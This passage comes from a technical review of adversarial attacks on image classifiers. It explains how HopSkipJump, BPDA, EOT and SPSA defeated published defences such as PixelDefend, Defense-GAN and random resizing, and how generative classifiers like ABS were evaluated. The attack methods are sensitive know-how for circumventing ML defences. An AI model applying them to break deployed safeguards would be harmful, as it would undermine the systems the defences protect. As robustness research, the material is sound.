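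HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also estimates a gradient direction, and does so far more cheaply. It puts to use the rejected moves that the Boundary Attack throws away. Let φ be +1 where the classifier errs and −1 where it is right. At a point x on the boundary, the attacker draws B random directions u of length 1 and computes

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

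Directions that lead into the adversarial region count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly straight across the boundary. For the three-value loss, suppose that the boundary passes through x and that the classifier errs wherever the loss is higher than at x. Of the four ±1 directions in the earlier table, three have positive slopes and so count +1. The fourth runs along the boundary and contributes nothing. Using only the signs of the slopes, the three add up to (3, −1, 1), which is only 15 degrees from the true gradient, (3, −1, 2).

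Each iteration of the attack starts with a binary search between the current adversarial image and the original to find a point very close to the boundary. The attacker then estimates the gradient's direction at that point, using 100 random probes at first and more in later iterations. The attacker moves along that direction, halving the step until the classifier misclassifies the image, and the next binary search brings the image back towards the original.

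The probe size δ again has to be neither too large nor too small. The bias from a curved boundary grows with δ²D², so δ should shrink in proportion to 1/D. But the binary search always stops slightly inside the adversarial region, and if δ is smaller than the remaining gap, every probe returns the same label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright set δ to the current image's distance from the original, divided by D, and made the binary search fine enough for that δ. They also subtracted the average of φ from each value of φ, which reduces the noise when most probes fall on one side of the boundary.

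The untargeted attacks reached these median L2 distances on undefended networks:

| Dataset | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump also has an L∞ version. After 1,000 queries it had found adversarial examples within 8/255 for about 70% of the CIFAR-10 images, a rate that the Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000. On ImageNet neither attack had converged by 25,000 queries, so the distances in the table's last column overstate how far away the nearest adversarial examples are.

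Later label-only attacks cut the number of queries further. *QEBA* (2020) estimates the gradient only within a small set of directions, found by principal component analysis of gradients from other networks. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at the same distance from the original image and selects the one that makes the classifier err when the other does not, so it does not need precise boundary points.

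## The first published defences re-tested (2018)

By late 2017 several research groups had designed defences that left attackers without a usable gradient, and they considered this a strength. In early 2018 two other groups attacked these defences. One mostly replaced the missing gradient with an approximation, and the other used SPSA wherever exact gradients failed.

### What defenders believed, and how they tested it

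Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of altering an image before classifying it. The first three were cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. The fourth dropped random pixels and rebuilt the smoothest image that fit the remaining ones, and the fifth, image quilting, reassembled the picture from small patches of clean photographs. They argued that the last two were strong defences because they were random and had no derivative. In their main ImageNet test, the attacker had the undefended network but did not know about the alteration. The network still classified 30–40% of the attacked images correctly with quilting or pixel-dropping, and 40–60% with averaging over random crops.

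Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness alone. Their defence resizes each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at random in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. A square of side r fits into the frame in (332 − r)² positions, which makes 12,528 possible patterns. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on an undefended Inception-v3 network, it misclassified every image, but with the defence added it still classified 96.9% correctly. In their hardest test, the attack targeted a small, fixed set of patterns together, and accuracy fell to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible".

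The NIPS machine-learning conference ran a contest that year in which attackers did not know which defence they faced. A team that added random resizing to an adversarially trained network came second out of 107 teams, with a score of 0.924. The same network without resizing scored 0.773, which would have placed it 56th. The team notes in the contest's report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), that random resizing needs no extra training.

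In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues describe the winning entry, a neural network that removes noise from an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. When they trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels, a little noise remained, and the classifier's later layers amplified it enough to cause wrong answers. They therefore trained the winning version to make the classifier's internal outputs on the cleaned image match those on the original. Their "white-box" tests attacked the classifier without the denoiser, and they concede in a footnote that such attacks are correctly called "oblivious".

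These tests were fair for the contest's threat model, and Liao and colleagues argued that attackers rarely have full access in practice. But Uesato and colleagues point out that a defended model with no robustness can score anywhere from zero to its clean accuracy under a transfer attack, depending on how closely the substitute model resembles it.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues re-tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose papers argued without a formal proof that they were robust against an attacker with full access. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design rather than learned by the network in training, and they described three kinds.

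Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed for one draw may be inaccurate for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds the output of one computation into the next many times. Over 3,072 steps, multiplying the gradient by 0.99 at each step would shrink it by a factor of more than ten trillion, and multiplying it by 1.01 would increase it by a similar factor.

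### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

Many of these defences have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans the image and f is an ordinary classifier. The cleaned image should look much like the input, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest differentiable replacement for g is therefore the identity function, whose derivative is 1. One step of BPDA from the current image x̂ goes as follows.

1. Run the real cleaning step to get g(x̂).
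2. Run the classifier on g(x̂) and compute the loss.
3. Differentiate the loss with respect to the classifier's input, at g(x̂).
4. Treat the result as the gradient with respect to x̂, take a step, and project as in PGD.

In symbols, the attacker uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In the staircase example, BPDA rounds the score as usual in the forward pass but ignores the rounding when it computes the slope, so the slope is 1. A step of 0.1 then takes the input from 0.43 to 0.53, where the classifier errs.

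The stand-in replaces g only in the backward pass. An attacker who used the identity in both passes would be attacking the undefended classifier and hoping the result transferred to the defended one. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing g in both passes failed completely against PixelDefend.

Thermometer encoding, another defence, needs a different stand-in. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. For level k, Athalye and colleagues used min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1) as the stand-in, which has slope 1 when the pixel value is above the level and 0 when it is below. (They write that rounding this function down recovers the code, but it has to be rounded up.) On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a network with thermometer encoding had kept 50% accuracy in its designers' tests, and BPDA reduced this to 0%.

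The designers had reported 80% accuracy under attack when the encoding was combined with adversarial training, and BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding does better, at about 50%. The encoded network had been trained against a weak attack, which did not make it robust to a stronger one. There was a warning sign in the original paper, where examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the designers' own white-box attack did.

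### EOT: averaging over random choices

Against a defence that applies a random transformation t, the attacker tries to raise the expected loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))]

At each step of EOT, the attacker draws a new set of transformations, differentiates the loss through each, and moves the image along the average gradient.

This answers the objection that 12,528 patterns are too many to attack, because the sampling error of an average over k draws falls in proportion to 1/√k, however many patterns exist. Using new draws also prevents the attack from overfitting to a fixed set of patterns, as Athalye and colleagues found it had in the original test. EOT cut accuracy under random resizing from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred in all ten runs. Quilting and pixel-dropping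 are random and non-differentiable, so they combined EOT with BPDA to attack those defences.

### Seven of the nine

Athalye and colleagues concluded that seven of the nine methods relied on obfuscated gradients. They counted six of these as fully circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly so. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack, which for the first seven methods was measured without any added adversarial training. L∞ limits use a brightness scale of 0 to 1.

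| Method | Dataset and limit | Gradient problem | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, L2 | Shattered, stochastic | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | Averaged gradients | 0% |
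| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 | Vanishing | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | None found | Iterative, exact gradients | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | None found | Iterative, exact gradients | 15% |

Two rows need qualification. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's neighbours are spread around it, and its inventors proposed it for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, without trying to fool the detector based on this measure. At ε = 0.015, the detector still passed 97% of them as benign.

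The figure for stochastic activation pruning came from a faulty re-implementation of the defence. The method randomly switches off neurons, mostly those with small outputs, and averages the classifier's predictions over many runs. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the 2018 re-implementation left out the averaging. To keep clean accuracy near 83%, Carlini then doubled the number of neurons sampled, which weakened the defence.

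The 2018 attack succeeded on fewer than half the images in a targeted test against a correct version of the defence, even with more than 10,000 steps. Examples computed on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, again a symptom of masking. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used a new form of BPDA, with the pruned network in the forward pass and the unpruned one in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, so the original conclusion that the defence fails is still correct, although the original attack does not support it.

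### PixelDefend

Purification starts from the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images, so moving an image towards more probable ones should undo the attack. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measured probability with a PixelCNN. This generative model goes through an image in reading order and predicts each pixel value from the ones before it:

p(X) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

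PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a set distance of the input, which for CIFAR-10 is 16 brightness levels. An exact search would take far too long, so the method goes through the image once and sets each value in turn. The PixelCNN uses the values already cleaned to assign a probability to each of the 256 brightness levels, and PixelDefend picks the most probable level within 16 of the input value. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

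Picking the most probable level is a discrete choice, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Song and colleagues built a differentiable version by writing out the whole procedure as one network, but each of the 3,072 choices depends on the earlier ones, and the gradient vanished during backpropagation through this chain. The attack ran for about ten hours on 100 images and returned them unchanged.

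They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find. They also argued that an attacker would struggle to fool both the generative model and the classifier, because the two were trained separately.

BPDA avoids the chain by running the purifier on the forward pass and treating it as the identity function on the backward pass. It cut accuracy to 9%, from the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported for a normally trained network at the same perturbation limit. Their headline figure of 70% was for PixelDefend combined with a network trained on FGSM examples. When Athalye and colleagues put PixelDefend in front of the stronger adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the combination was no more robust than that network alone.

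A PixelCNN can also serve as a detector that rejects improbable images, and Uesato and colleagues tested this use separately. They scored images in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one pixel value. Probable images have low scores. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.02 bits. With a threshold of 4.68, the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean images and caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples at ε = 8.

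They then had PGD minimise a combined objective,

margin(x) + λ · (−log p(x))

where λ sets the weight on probability. Exact gradients are available here because the PixelCNN can score a finished image in one pass, without the long chain of choices. The detection rate fell to 0%. The new adversarial examples were more probable under the model than the photographs they came from, which contradicts both the idea that adversarial examples are necessarily improbable and the argument that an attacker can't fool both models at once.

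### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, purify with a generative adversarial network. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image resembling the training data. Defense-GAN searches for the code whose image is closest to the input x and gives that image to the classifier. The search runs gradient descent, usually for 200 steps from each of ten random starts:

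zₗ₊₁ = zₗ − η ∇_z ‖G(zₗ) − x‖²

An attacker who wants the exact gradient must find out how the final code depends on x. Write Jₗ for the derivative of zₗ with respect to x, Hₗ for the second derivatives of the squared error with respect to z, and Mₗ for its mixed second derivatives in z and x. The chain rule gives

Jₗ₊₁ = (I − ηHₗ) Jₗ − ηMₗ

The first step's contribution therefore passes through 199 further matrix factors. If the error surface curves downwards in some direction, the factors in that direction are larger than 1 and the product can explode. If it curves upwards and the steps are small, early contributions shrink. Every factor also involves second derivatives of the generator, so the calculation takes a lot of computing.

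On MNIST, white-box attacks left Defense-GAN with 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy, depending on the classifier and the attack. Samangouei and colleagues saw the long loop as a strength. For one classifier, accuracy under FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. But more steps also reproduce clean digits more accurately, and accuracy under attack would also rise if the gradient became less useful to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues were suspicious because the Carlini–Wagner attack had failed on most images even with no limit on distortion.

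The first attack on Defense-GAN used reparameterisation, searching over latent codes instead of pixels. Every candidate is then a generator output G(z), which a perfect purifier would return unchanged, and the gradient has to pass through the generator only once. The attack found adversarial examples for every image, with an average L2 distortion, divided by the number of pixels, of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended network. These examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its own search over latent codes is imperfect and returned slightly different images. BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%.

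Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues completed the break in a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They also searched over latent codes, but added random noise to G(z) and averaged the classifier's margin over 100 draws, as in EOT. The noise represents the purifier's error, so the attack searches for images that remain adversarial after the purifier shifts them slightly. Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings from the 2018 re-test, which used 20,000 descent steps, and to 5% with the original 200 steps and a wider range of noise levels.

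The tests allowed large perturbations, up to an L2 distance of about 4.0 (0.0051 after division by the 784 pixels), while attacks on an undefended network needed only 1.45 on average. The results refute the original white-box claims, but they do not rule out that the defences give some benefit against much smaller perturbations.

### Which defences needed SPSA

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions independently. They first repeated the kind of test each defence's designers had used, then ran a stronger attack.

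| Defence | Dataset and L∞ limit | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Stronger attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD through the whole model | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Averaged exact gradients | about 1% |

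Only the first two needed estimated gradients. JPEG compression rounds its data, so its exact derivative is useless, but it runs fast enough for SPSA to query it thousands of times. PixelDefend has the vanishing-gradient problem and is also slow. Uesato and colleagues replaced its one-value-at-a-time search with gradient descent on the PixelCNN's likelihood, which avoids running the model once per pixel. The defence was still so slow that they tested only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the other defences. With 100 images, an accuracy of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%. The different purifier may also explain why their starting figure of 75% is so far above the 46% in the original paper.

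The guided denoiser, which won the contest, is an ordinary neural network, and so is the classifier behind it. Together they form one longer network with a usable gradient, and standard PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The designers had tested the defence only with attacks that left the denoiser out.

Exact gradients were also enough to defeat random resizing. Uesato and colleagues drew a new resizing pattern at each step and differentiated through it, so the attack averaged over patterns as it ran. Their perturbation limit was a quarter of the one in the ICLR re-test, but accuracy still fell to about 1%.

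### BPDA compared with numerical estimation

BPDA requires the classifier's weights, a working copy of the defence, and a differentiable function that approximates the part of the defence without a useful gradient. SPSA requires none of these, although its probe size still has to suit the defence.

BPDA needs far less computation than SPSA. Song and colleagues reported that PixelDefend purified 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card. At that speed, the single purification in a BPDA step would take about 0.3 seconds, and the step also needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. An SPSA step with 8,192 directions needs 16,384 purifications, which would take about 76 minutes.

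SPSA has the advantage of measuring the defended model itself, while BPDA relies on an assumption about it. If a defence turned each image into its photographic negative before classification, using the identity as BPDA's approximation would give the wrong sign for every pixel and push the image away from misclassification. Real failures are less obvious. BPDA left Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy where a better-designed attack left it with 3%, probably because the identity ignores how the purifier reshapes the perturbation. Dhillon and Carlini warn that attacks often do worse with BPDA than without it unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

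Numerical gradient estimates can fail when a defence is randomised, as well as when its outputs barely change between probes. Suppose the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the probe size is 0.01. A slope estimated from two queries then has noise of about 7. Averaging over 8,192 directions reduces the noise to about 0.08 per pixel value, which may still be larger than a small slope. EOT works better against such a defence, provided the attacker can differentiate through the defence or combine EOT with BPDA.

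The two approaches give nearly the same result on PixelDefend, though on different versions of the purifier. Because the approaches have largely different weaknesses, this agreement makes it unlikely that either result is an artefact of the method used. SPSA can also be used to check exact gradients where they are available, as Uesato and colleagues did on an adversarially trained network.

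## Classifiers built from generative models of each class (2018–2020)

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN clean an image with a generative model and then pass it to an ordinary classifier. Schott and colleagues argue that this classifier is still as easy to fool as before. They and several other groups used generative models to choose the label instead of a separate classifier. The gradients of these classifiers are hard to compute, so their reported robustness was measured largely with attacks that estimate gradients or do without them.

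### Classification by Bayes' rule

An ordinary network learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the image given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every label, and the ten digits in MNIST are about equally common, so the classifier picks the digit whose model gives the image the highest probability. If an image is twice as probable under the model for "3" as under the model for "5", and its probability under the other models is negligible, the probability of "3" is two thirds.

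Another advantage of a generative classifier is that it can give an image a low likelihood under all ten digits. A softmax network must divide all its probability among the digits, even when the image is random noise. Schott and colleagues tested this by starting from noise and adjusting it until a model gave some digit a probability of at least 0.9. An undefended network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues both reached that probability on images no person would recognise as digits, but the generative classifier did not.

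### Analysis by synthesis

Schott and colleagues named their model analysis by synthesis, or ABS. It contains ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit, trained on images of that digit. In each autoencoder, a decoder network G turns a latent code z, a list of eight numbers, into an image, and an encoder network produces candidate codes for a given image. The model treats an image x as the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise and assumes that the codes follow a standard normal distribution p(z).

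Computing p(x) exactly would mean averaging over every possible code. Training instead raises a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes, and E averages over codes drawn from it. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from those codes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, so the second term penalises unusual codes.

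The encoder is itself a neural network that an attacker could fool, so ABS uses it only in training. To classify an image, ABS searches for the best code for each digit y directly. Apart from constants, the score is

ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − ‖z‖² / 2 ]

where σ² is the variance of the noise. For each digit, ABS tries 8,000 random codes, takes the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. It then exponentiates the ten scores, adds a small constant to each and rescales them to sum to one. The constant makes the probabilities approach one tenth each when no digit fits the image.

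A variant, Binary ABS, first sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. It also multiplies each digit's score by a fixed factor between 0.96 and 1.06 to improve accuracy. Both versions classify 99.0% of clean test digits correctly.

### How the search hides the gradient

The search blocks ordinary backpropagation in two ways. Choosing the best of 8,000 codes is a discrete step, and the 50 descent steps form a long chain like the one in Defense-GAN. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the missing gradients might give ABS an "unfair advantage" in tests.

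Estimating the gradient numerically is possible but takes a lot of computation. Classifying one image takes 10 × (8,000 + 50) = 80,500 decoder evaluations. A central-difference gradient for a 784-pixel digit needs 1,568 classifications, or about 126 million decoder evaluations.

There is a cheaper route when the search has converged. At a maximum, a small change in z leaves the score unchanged to first order, so the attacker can hold the best code z* fixed and differentiate only with respect to the image:

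∇ₓ ℓ_y(x) = ( G_y(z*) − x ) / σ²

The gradient points from the image to its best reconstruction. For a wrong digit c and the true digit y, the gradient of ℓ_c − ℓ_y is the difference between the two reconstructions, divided by σ². An attacker would therefore add ink where the reconstruction for c has more than the one for y, and remove ink where it has less. The formula is only approximate if the search stops early or jumps between codes.

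The Latent Descent attack, which Schott and colleagues designed for ABS, uses part of this idea. It follows the gradient of a wrong digit's score but does not use the gradient of the right digit's score. At each step it finds the most likely wrong digit and moves the image 1% of the way towards that digit's reconstruction. Once the label changes, it uses binary searches to reduce the perturbation.

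### A lower bound from two distances

The structure of ABS also allows a calculation that is unavailable for most networks. Let r be the L2 distance from the image to its reconstruction by the correct decoder, and let d be the distance to the nearest image that a given wrong decoder can produce. Leave out the penalty on unusual codes for a moment. ABS then chooses the digit with the closest reconstruction. A perturbation of size ε can increase r by at most ε and reduce d by at most ε, so the wrong digit cannot win while r + ε < d − ε. The image is therefore safe for any

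ε < (d − r) / 2

With r = 2 and d = 4, no perturbation smaller than 1 can make that digit win. Including the penalty on the correct code, and giving the wrong digit the benefit of no penalty at all, changes the bound to

ε < ( d² − r² − σ²‖z*‖² ) / 2(d + r)

(The paper prints d instead of d² in the formula's numerator, which does not follow from the two bounds the formula combines.) The value for the whole image is the smallest of the values for the nine wrong digits.

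Schott and colleagues report an average bound of 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS over the MNIST test set. An earlier method that trained a network for provable robustness had reached 0.48 with similar clean accuracy. The median L∞ bound was only 0.06.

The L2 figure is not strictly proven, because it assumes that the search finds the nearest image the wrong decoder can produce. The true d is the distance to that image. If the search misses it and returns one farther away, the calculated bound is too large. Schott and colleagues consider their estimates tight because the search covers only eight smooth dimensions and starts from many points.

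### Many attacks on each image

ABS received one of the broadest evaluations of any defence up to that time. Schott and colleagues ran every applicable attack on each image and kept the smallest successful perturbation. The attacks included transfer attacks, the Boundary Attack, random noise, Latent Descent, and versions of the standard gradient attacks that used coordinate-wise finite differences with several probe sizes. Gradient estimates from NES did no better than those from finite differences.

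For L0 they introduced the Pointwise Attack, which needs only labels. It turns random pixels fully black or white until the classifier misclassifies the image, then restores as many of them as it can while keeping the image misclassified. It stops when restoring any single pixel would bring back the right label. The set of pixels still altered may be much larger than the smallest possible set, so they ran the attack ten times per image for the L0 results.

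The comparison covered four other classifiers: a plain convolutional network, the same type of network with pixels rounded to 0 or 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier over the training images, and the adversarially trained network. In the tables below, "estimated" means the attack used finite differences. For the rounded network, "exact" means the attack ignored the rounding in the backward pass, as BPDA does with the identity function.

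Accuracy within an L∞ limit of 0.3 was as follows:

| Attack | Plain network | Rounded network | Nearest neighbour | Adversarially trained | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0% | 85% | 78% | 92% | 88% | 73% |
| FGSM, exact | 4% | 77% | – | 93% | – | – |
| FGSM, estimated | 21% | 71% | 68% | 89% | 85% | 34% |
| DeepFool, exact | 0% | 74% | – | 90% | – | – |
| DeepFool, estimated | 0% | 67% | 26% | 90% | 78% | 39% |
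| Iterated steps, exact | 0% | 70% | – | 90% | – | – |
| Iterated steps, estimated | 37% | 70% | 43% | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| Iterated with momentum, exact | 0% | 71% | – | 90% | – | – |
| Iterated with momentum, estimated | 36% | 69% | 26% | 89% | 85% | 17% |
| All attacks | 0% | 64% | 22% | 88% | 77% | 8% |
| Median distance, all attacks | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Transfer attacks alone would have put the robust accuracy of ABS at 73%. Iterated steps along estimated gradients reduced it to 13%, and all the attacks together reduced it to 8%. ABS is not robust at this limit, which its designers discovered because they kept testing with estimated gradients when exact ones were unavailable.

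This weakness arises because ABS classifies images by their L2 distance from a reconstruction. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image by 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in L2, several times the distance that ABS can withstand.

Binary ABS does much better because a change of 0.3 cannot push a black or white pixel past the threshold of 0.5. Most of the benefit seems to come from the rounding, since the rounded network keeps 64% accuracy without a generative model.

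The L2 results, with a limit of 1.5, put the models in a different order:

| Attack | Plain network | Rounded network | Nearest neighbour | Adversarially trained | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 14% | 38% | 90% | 94% | 86% | 94% |
| Gaussian noise | 96% | 92% | 91% | 96% | 89% | 98% |
| Boundary Attack | 21% | 84% | 73% | 37% | 91% | 83% |
| Pointwise Attack | 91% | 71% | 89% | 71% | 87% | 94% |
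| One step, exact | 48% | 50% | – | 96% | – | – |
| One step, estimated | 42% | 51% | 79% | 88% | 68% | 89% |
| DeepFool, exact | 18% | 11% | – | 91% | – | – |
| DeepFool, estimated | 30% | 5% | 55% | 90% | 41% | 83% |
| Iterated steps, exact | 13% | 11% | – | 88% | – | – |
| Iterated steps, estimated | 37% | 50% | 62% | 88% | 63% | 87% |
| Latent Descent | – | – | – | – | 97% | 85% |
| All attacks | 8% | 3% | 53% | 35% | 39% | 80% |
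| Median distance, all attacks | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

ABS keeps 80% accuracy under attack, far more than any other model. Its accuracy was between 83% and 85% under each of three quite different attacks: the Boundary Attack, DeepFool with estimated gradients, and Latent Descent. Their similar results make a large hidden weakness less likely but don't rule one out.

Rounding pixels to black or white makes Binary ABS less robust under L2, because an attacker who raises a black pixel to 0.5 uses only half a unit of distance, but the model treats the pixel as fully white. Schott and colleagues exploited this by resetting every altered pixel to either its clean value or the threshold, which shortened the perturbations without changing the label. Even so, accuracy was 91% under the Boundary Attack and 97% under Latent Descent, the attack built for this family of models, while it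 was 41% under DeepFool with estimated gradients.

For L0 the evaluators could use only attacks that need labels. Accuracy is for a limit of 12 changed pixels:

| Attack | Plain network | Rounded network | Nearest neighbour | Adversarially trained | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random black and white pixels | 91% | 88% | 88% | 56% | 96% | 95% |
| Pointwise Attack, ten runs | 19% | 39% | 34% | 0% | 82% | 78% |
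| All attacks | 19% | 38% | 34% | 0% | 82% | 78% |
| Median pixels changed, all attacks | 9 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 36 | 22 |

Adversarial training against L∞ changes made the network less robust here than an undefended one, and changing four pixels was typically enough to fool it. The figure of 36 pixels for Binary ABS may overstate its robustness. The L2 attacks fooled that model with a median distance of 1.3, which is enough to move only six fully black or white pixels to the threshold. Either those attacks relied mostly on grey pixels at the edges of strokes, or the Pointwise Attack changed many more pixels than it needed to.

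### Where estimated gradients fell short

The plain network has a usable gradient, so comparing exact and estimated gradients on it shows how much estimation can weaken an attack. Iterated L∞ steps reduced accuracy to 0% with exact gradients, but only to 37% with estimated ones. Both versions found a median distance of 0.08. Estimation therefore worked well on more than half of the images but failed on over a third, even when the attack was allowed almost four times the median distance.

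A plausible reason is that the loss saturates. When the network is almost certain of the right digit, the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat, and the difference between two queries can disappear in rounding error. DeepFool uses differences between class scores, which do not flatten like this, and the version with estimated gradients also reduced accuracy to 0%. If a score-based attack fails, it may therefore make sense to change the loss before adding queries.

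Gradient estimation worked better on the network that rounds its input pixels. DeepFool reduced accuracy to 5% with finite differences, which can push a grey pixel across the rounding threshold, and to 11% when it ignored the rounding in the backward pass.

Iterated L2 steps left the adversarially trained network with 88% accuracy whether they used exact or estimated gradients, and an evaluator might have taken the match as confirmation of that figure. The Boundary Attack left it with 37%. Comparing exact and estimated gradients would never reveal this failure, because both attacks followed the slope of the same local surface near the current image. Schott and colleagues note that the network performs little better than simple rounding of the input, which would also make its local slopes a poor guide to distant boundaries.

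These tables include no exact-gradient results for ABS, so they don't show how much estimating the gradients weakened the attacks. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) labels the ABS scores as upper bounds that depend on estimated gradients when it reprints them beside those of newly trained networks.

### Deep Bayes and the argument from SPSA

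Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, proposed a faster classifier of the same general kind, called deep Bayes. It keeps the encoder at test time. For each class, it draws ten random codes from the encoder and uses a weighted average over them to approximate the joint probability of the image and label. ABS needs thousands of codes and dozens of descent steps for the same purpose.

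Li and colleagues compared several ways of connecting the image x, the label y and the code z. Four of their designs were generative:

| Name | Factorisation of p(x, z, y) |
|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y given z) p(x given z and y) |
| GFY | p(y) p(z given y) p(x given z and y) |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y given z) p(x given z) |
| GBY | p(y) p(z given y) p(x given z) |

ABS corresponds to GFY. In GBZ and GBY, the image depends on the label only through the latent code, which acts as a bottleneck. GBZ appeared the most robust in the tests.

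Their fully generative models classified fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so they tested these models on MNIST and on a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and frogs. For all ten classes, they gave the generative classifier features from a middle layer of VGG16, an ordinary pretrained network, which raised clean accuracy to about 90%. They also added detectors that reject suspicious inputs, including one that flags unusual patterns in the class probabilities.

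Because the codes are random but differentiable, PGD can run on deep Bayes directly. Li and colleagues used SPSA as a check for gradient masking, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on the two-class problem:

| Model | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, SPSA | Two classes, PGD | Two classes, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 4.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 96.4% |
| GBZ | 29.7% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| GBY | 7.4% | 71.0% | 67.9% | 96.4% |
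| GFY | 2.3% | 55.9% | 67.3% | 96.3% |

SPSA was much weaker than PGD in every case, and attacks transferred from substitute networks were also weaker than PGD. Li and colleagues reasoned that if gradient masking had protected the models, attacks that avoid the models' gradients should have done better than attacks that use them. They concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the robustness.

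The premise supports only half of that conclusion. If a gradient-free attack beats PGD, the gradients are misleading, but if it loses, PGD may be strong, or both attacks may be weak and SPSA the weaker. On the staircase classifier, for example, exact gradients and finite differences with a small probe both fail. The comparison therefore shows that PGD misses less of the adversarial risk than SPSA does, but not how much PGD still misses.

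Deep Bayes is also a poor target for SPSA, which magnifies the noise from the new codes drawn in each classification.

Li and colleagues' own results give another reason to be cautious about PGD. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, GBZ kept 31% accuracy under PGD in the full test, but 5% under a version with momentum. On the two-class problem at ε = 0.1, the figures were 66% and 38%. Momentum averages successive gradients, which should not help so much if each gradient already gives the attack a good direction.

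### Attacking one term of the loss

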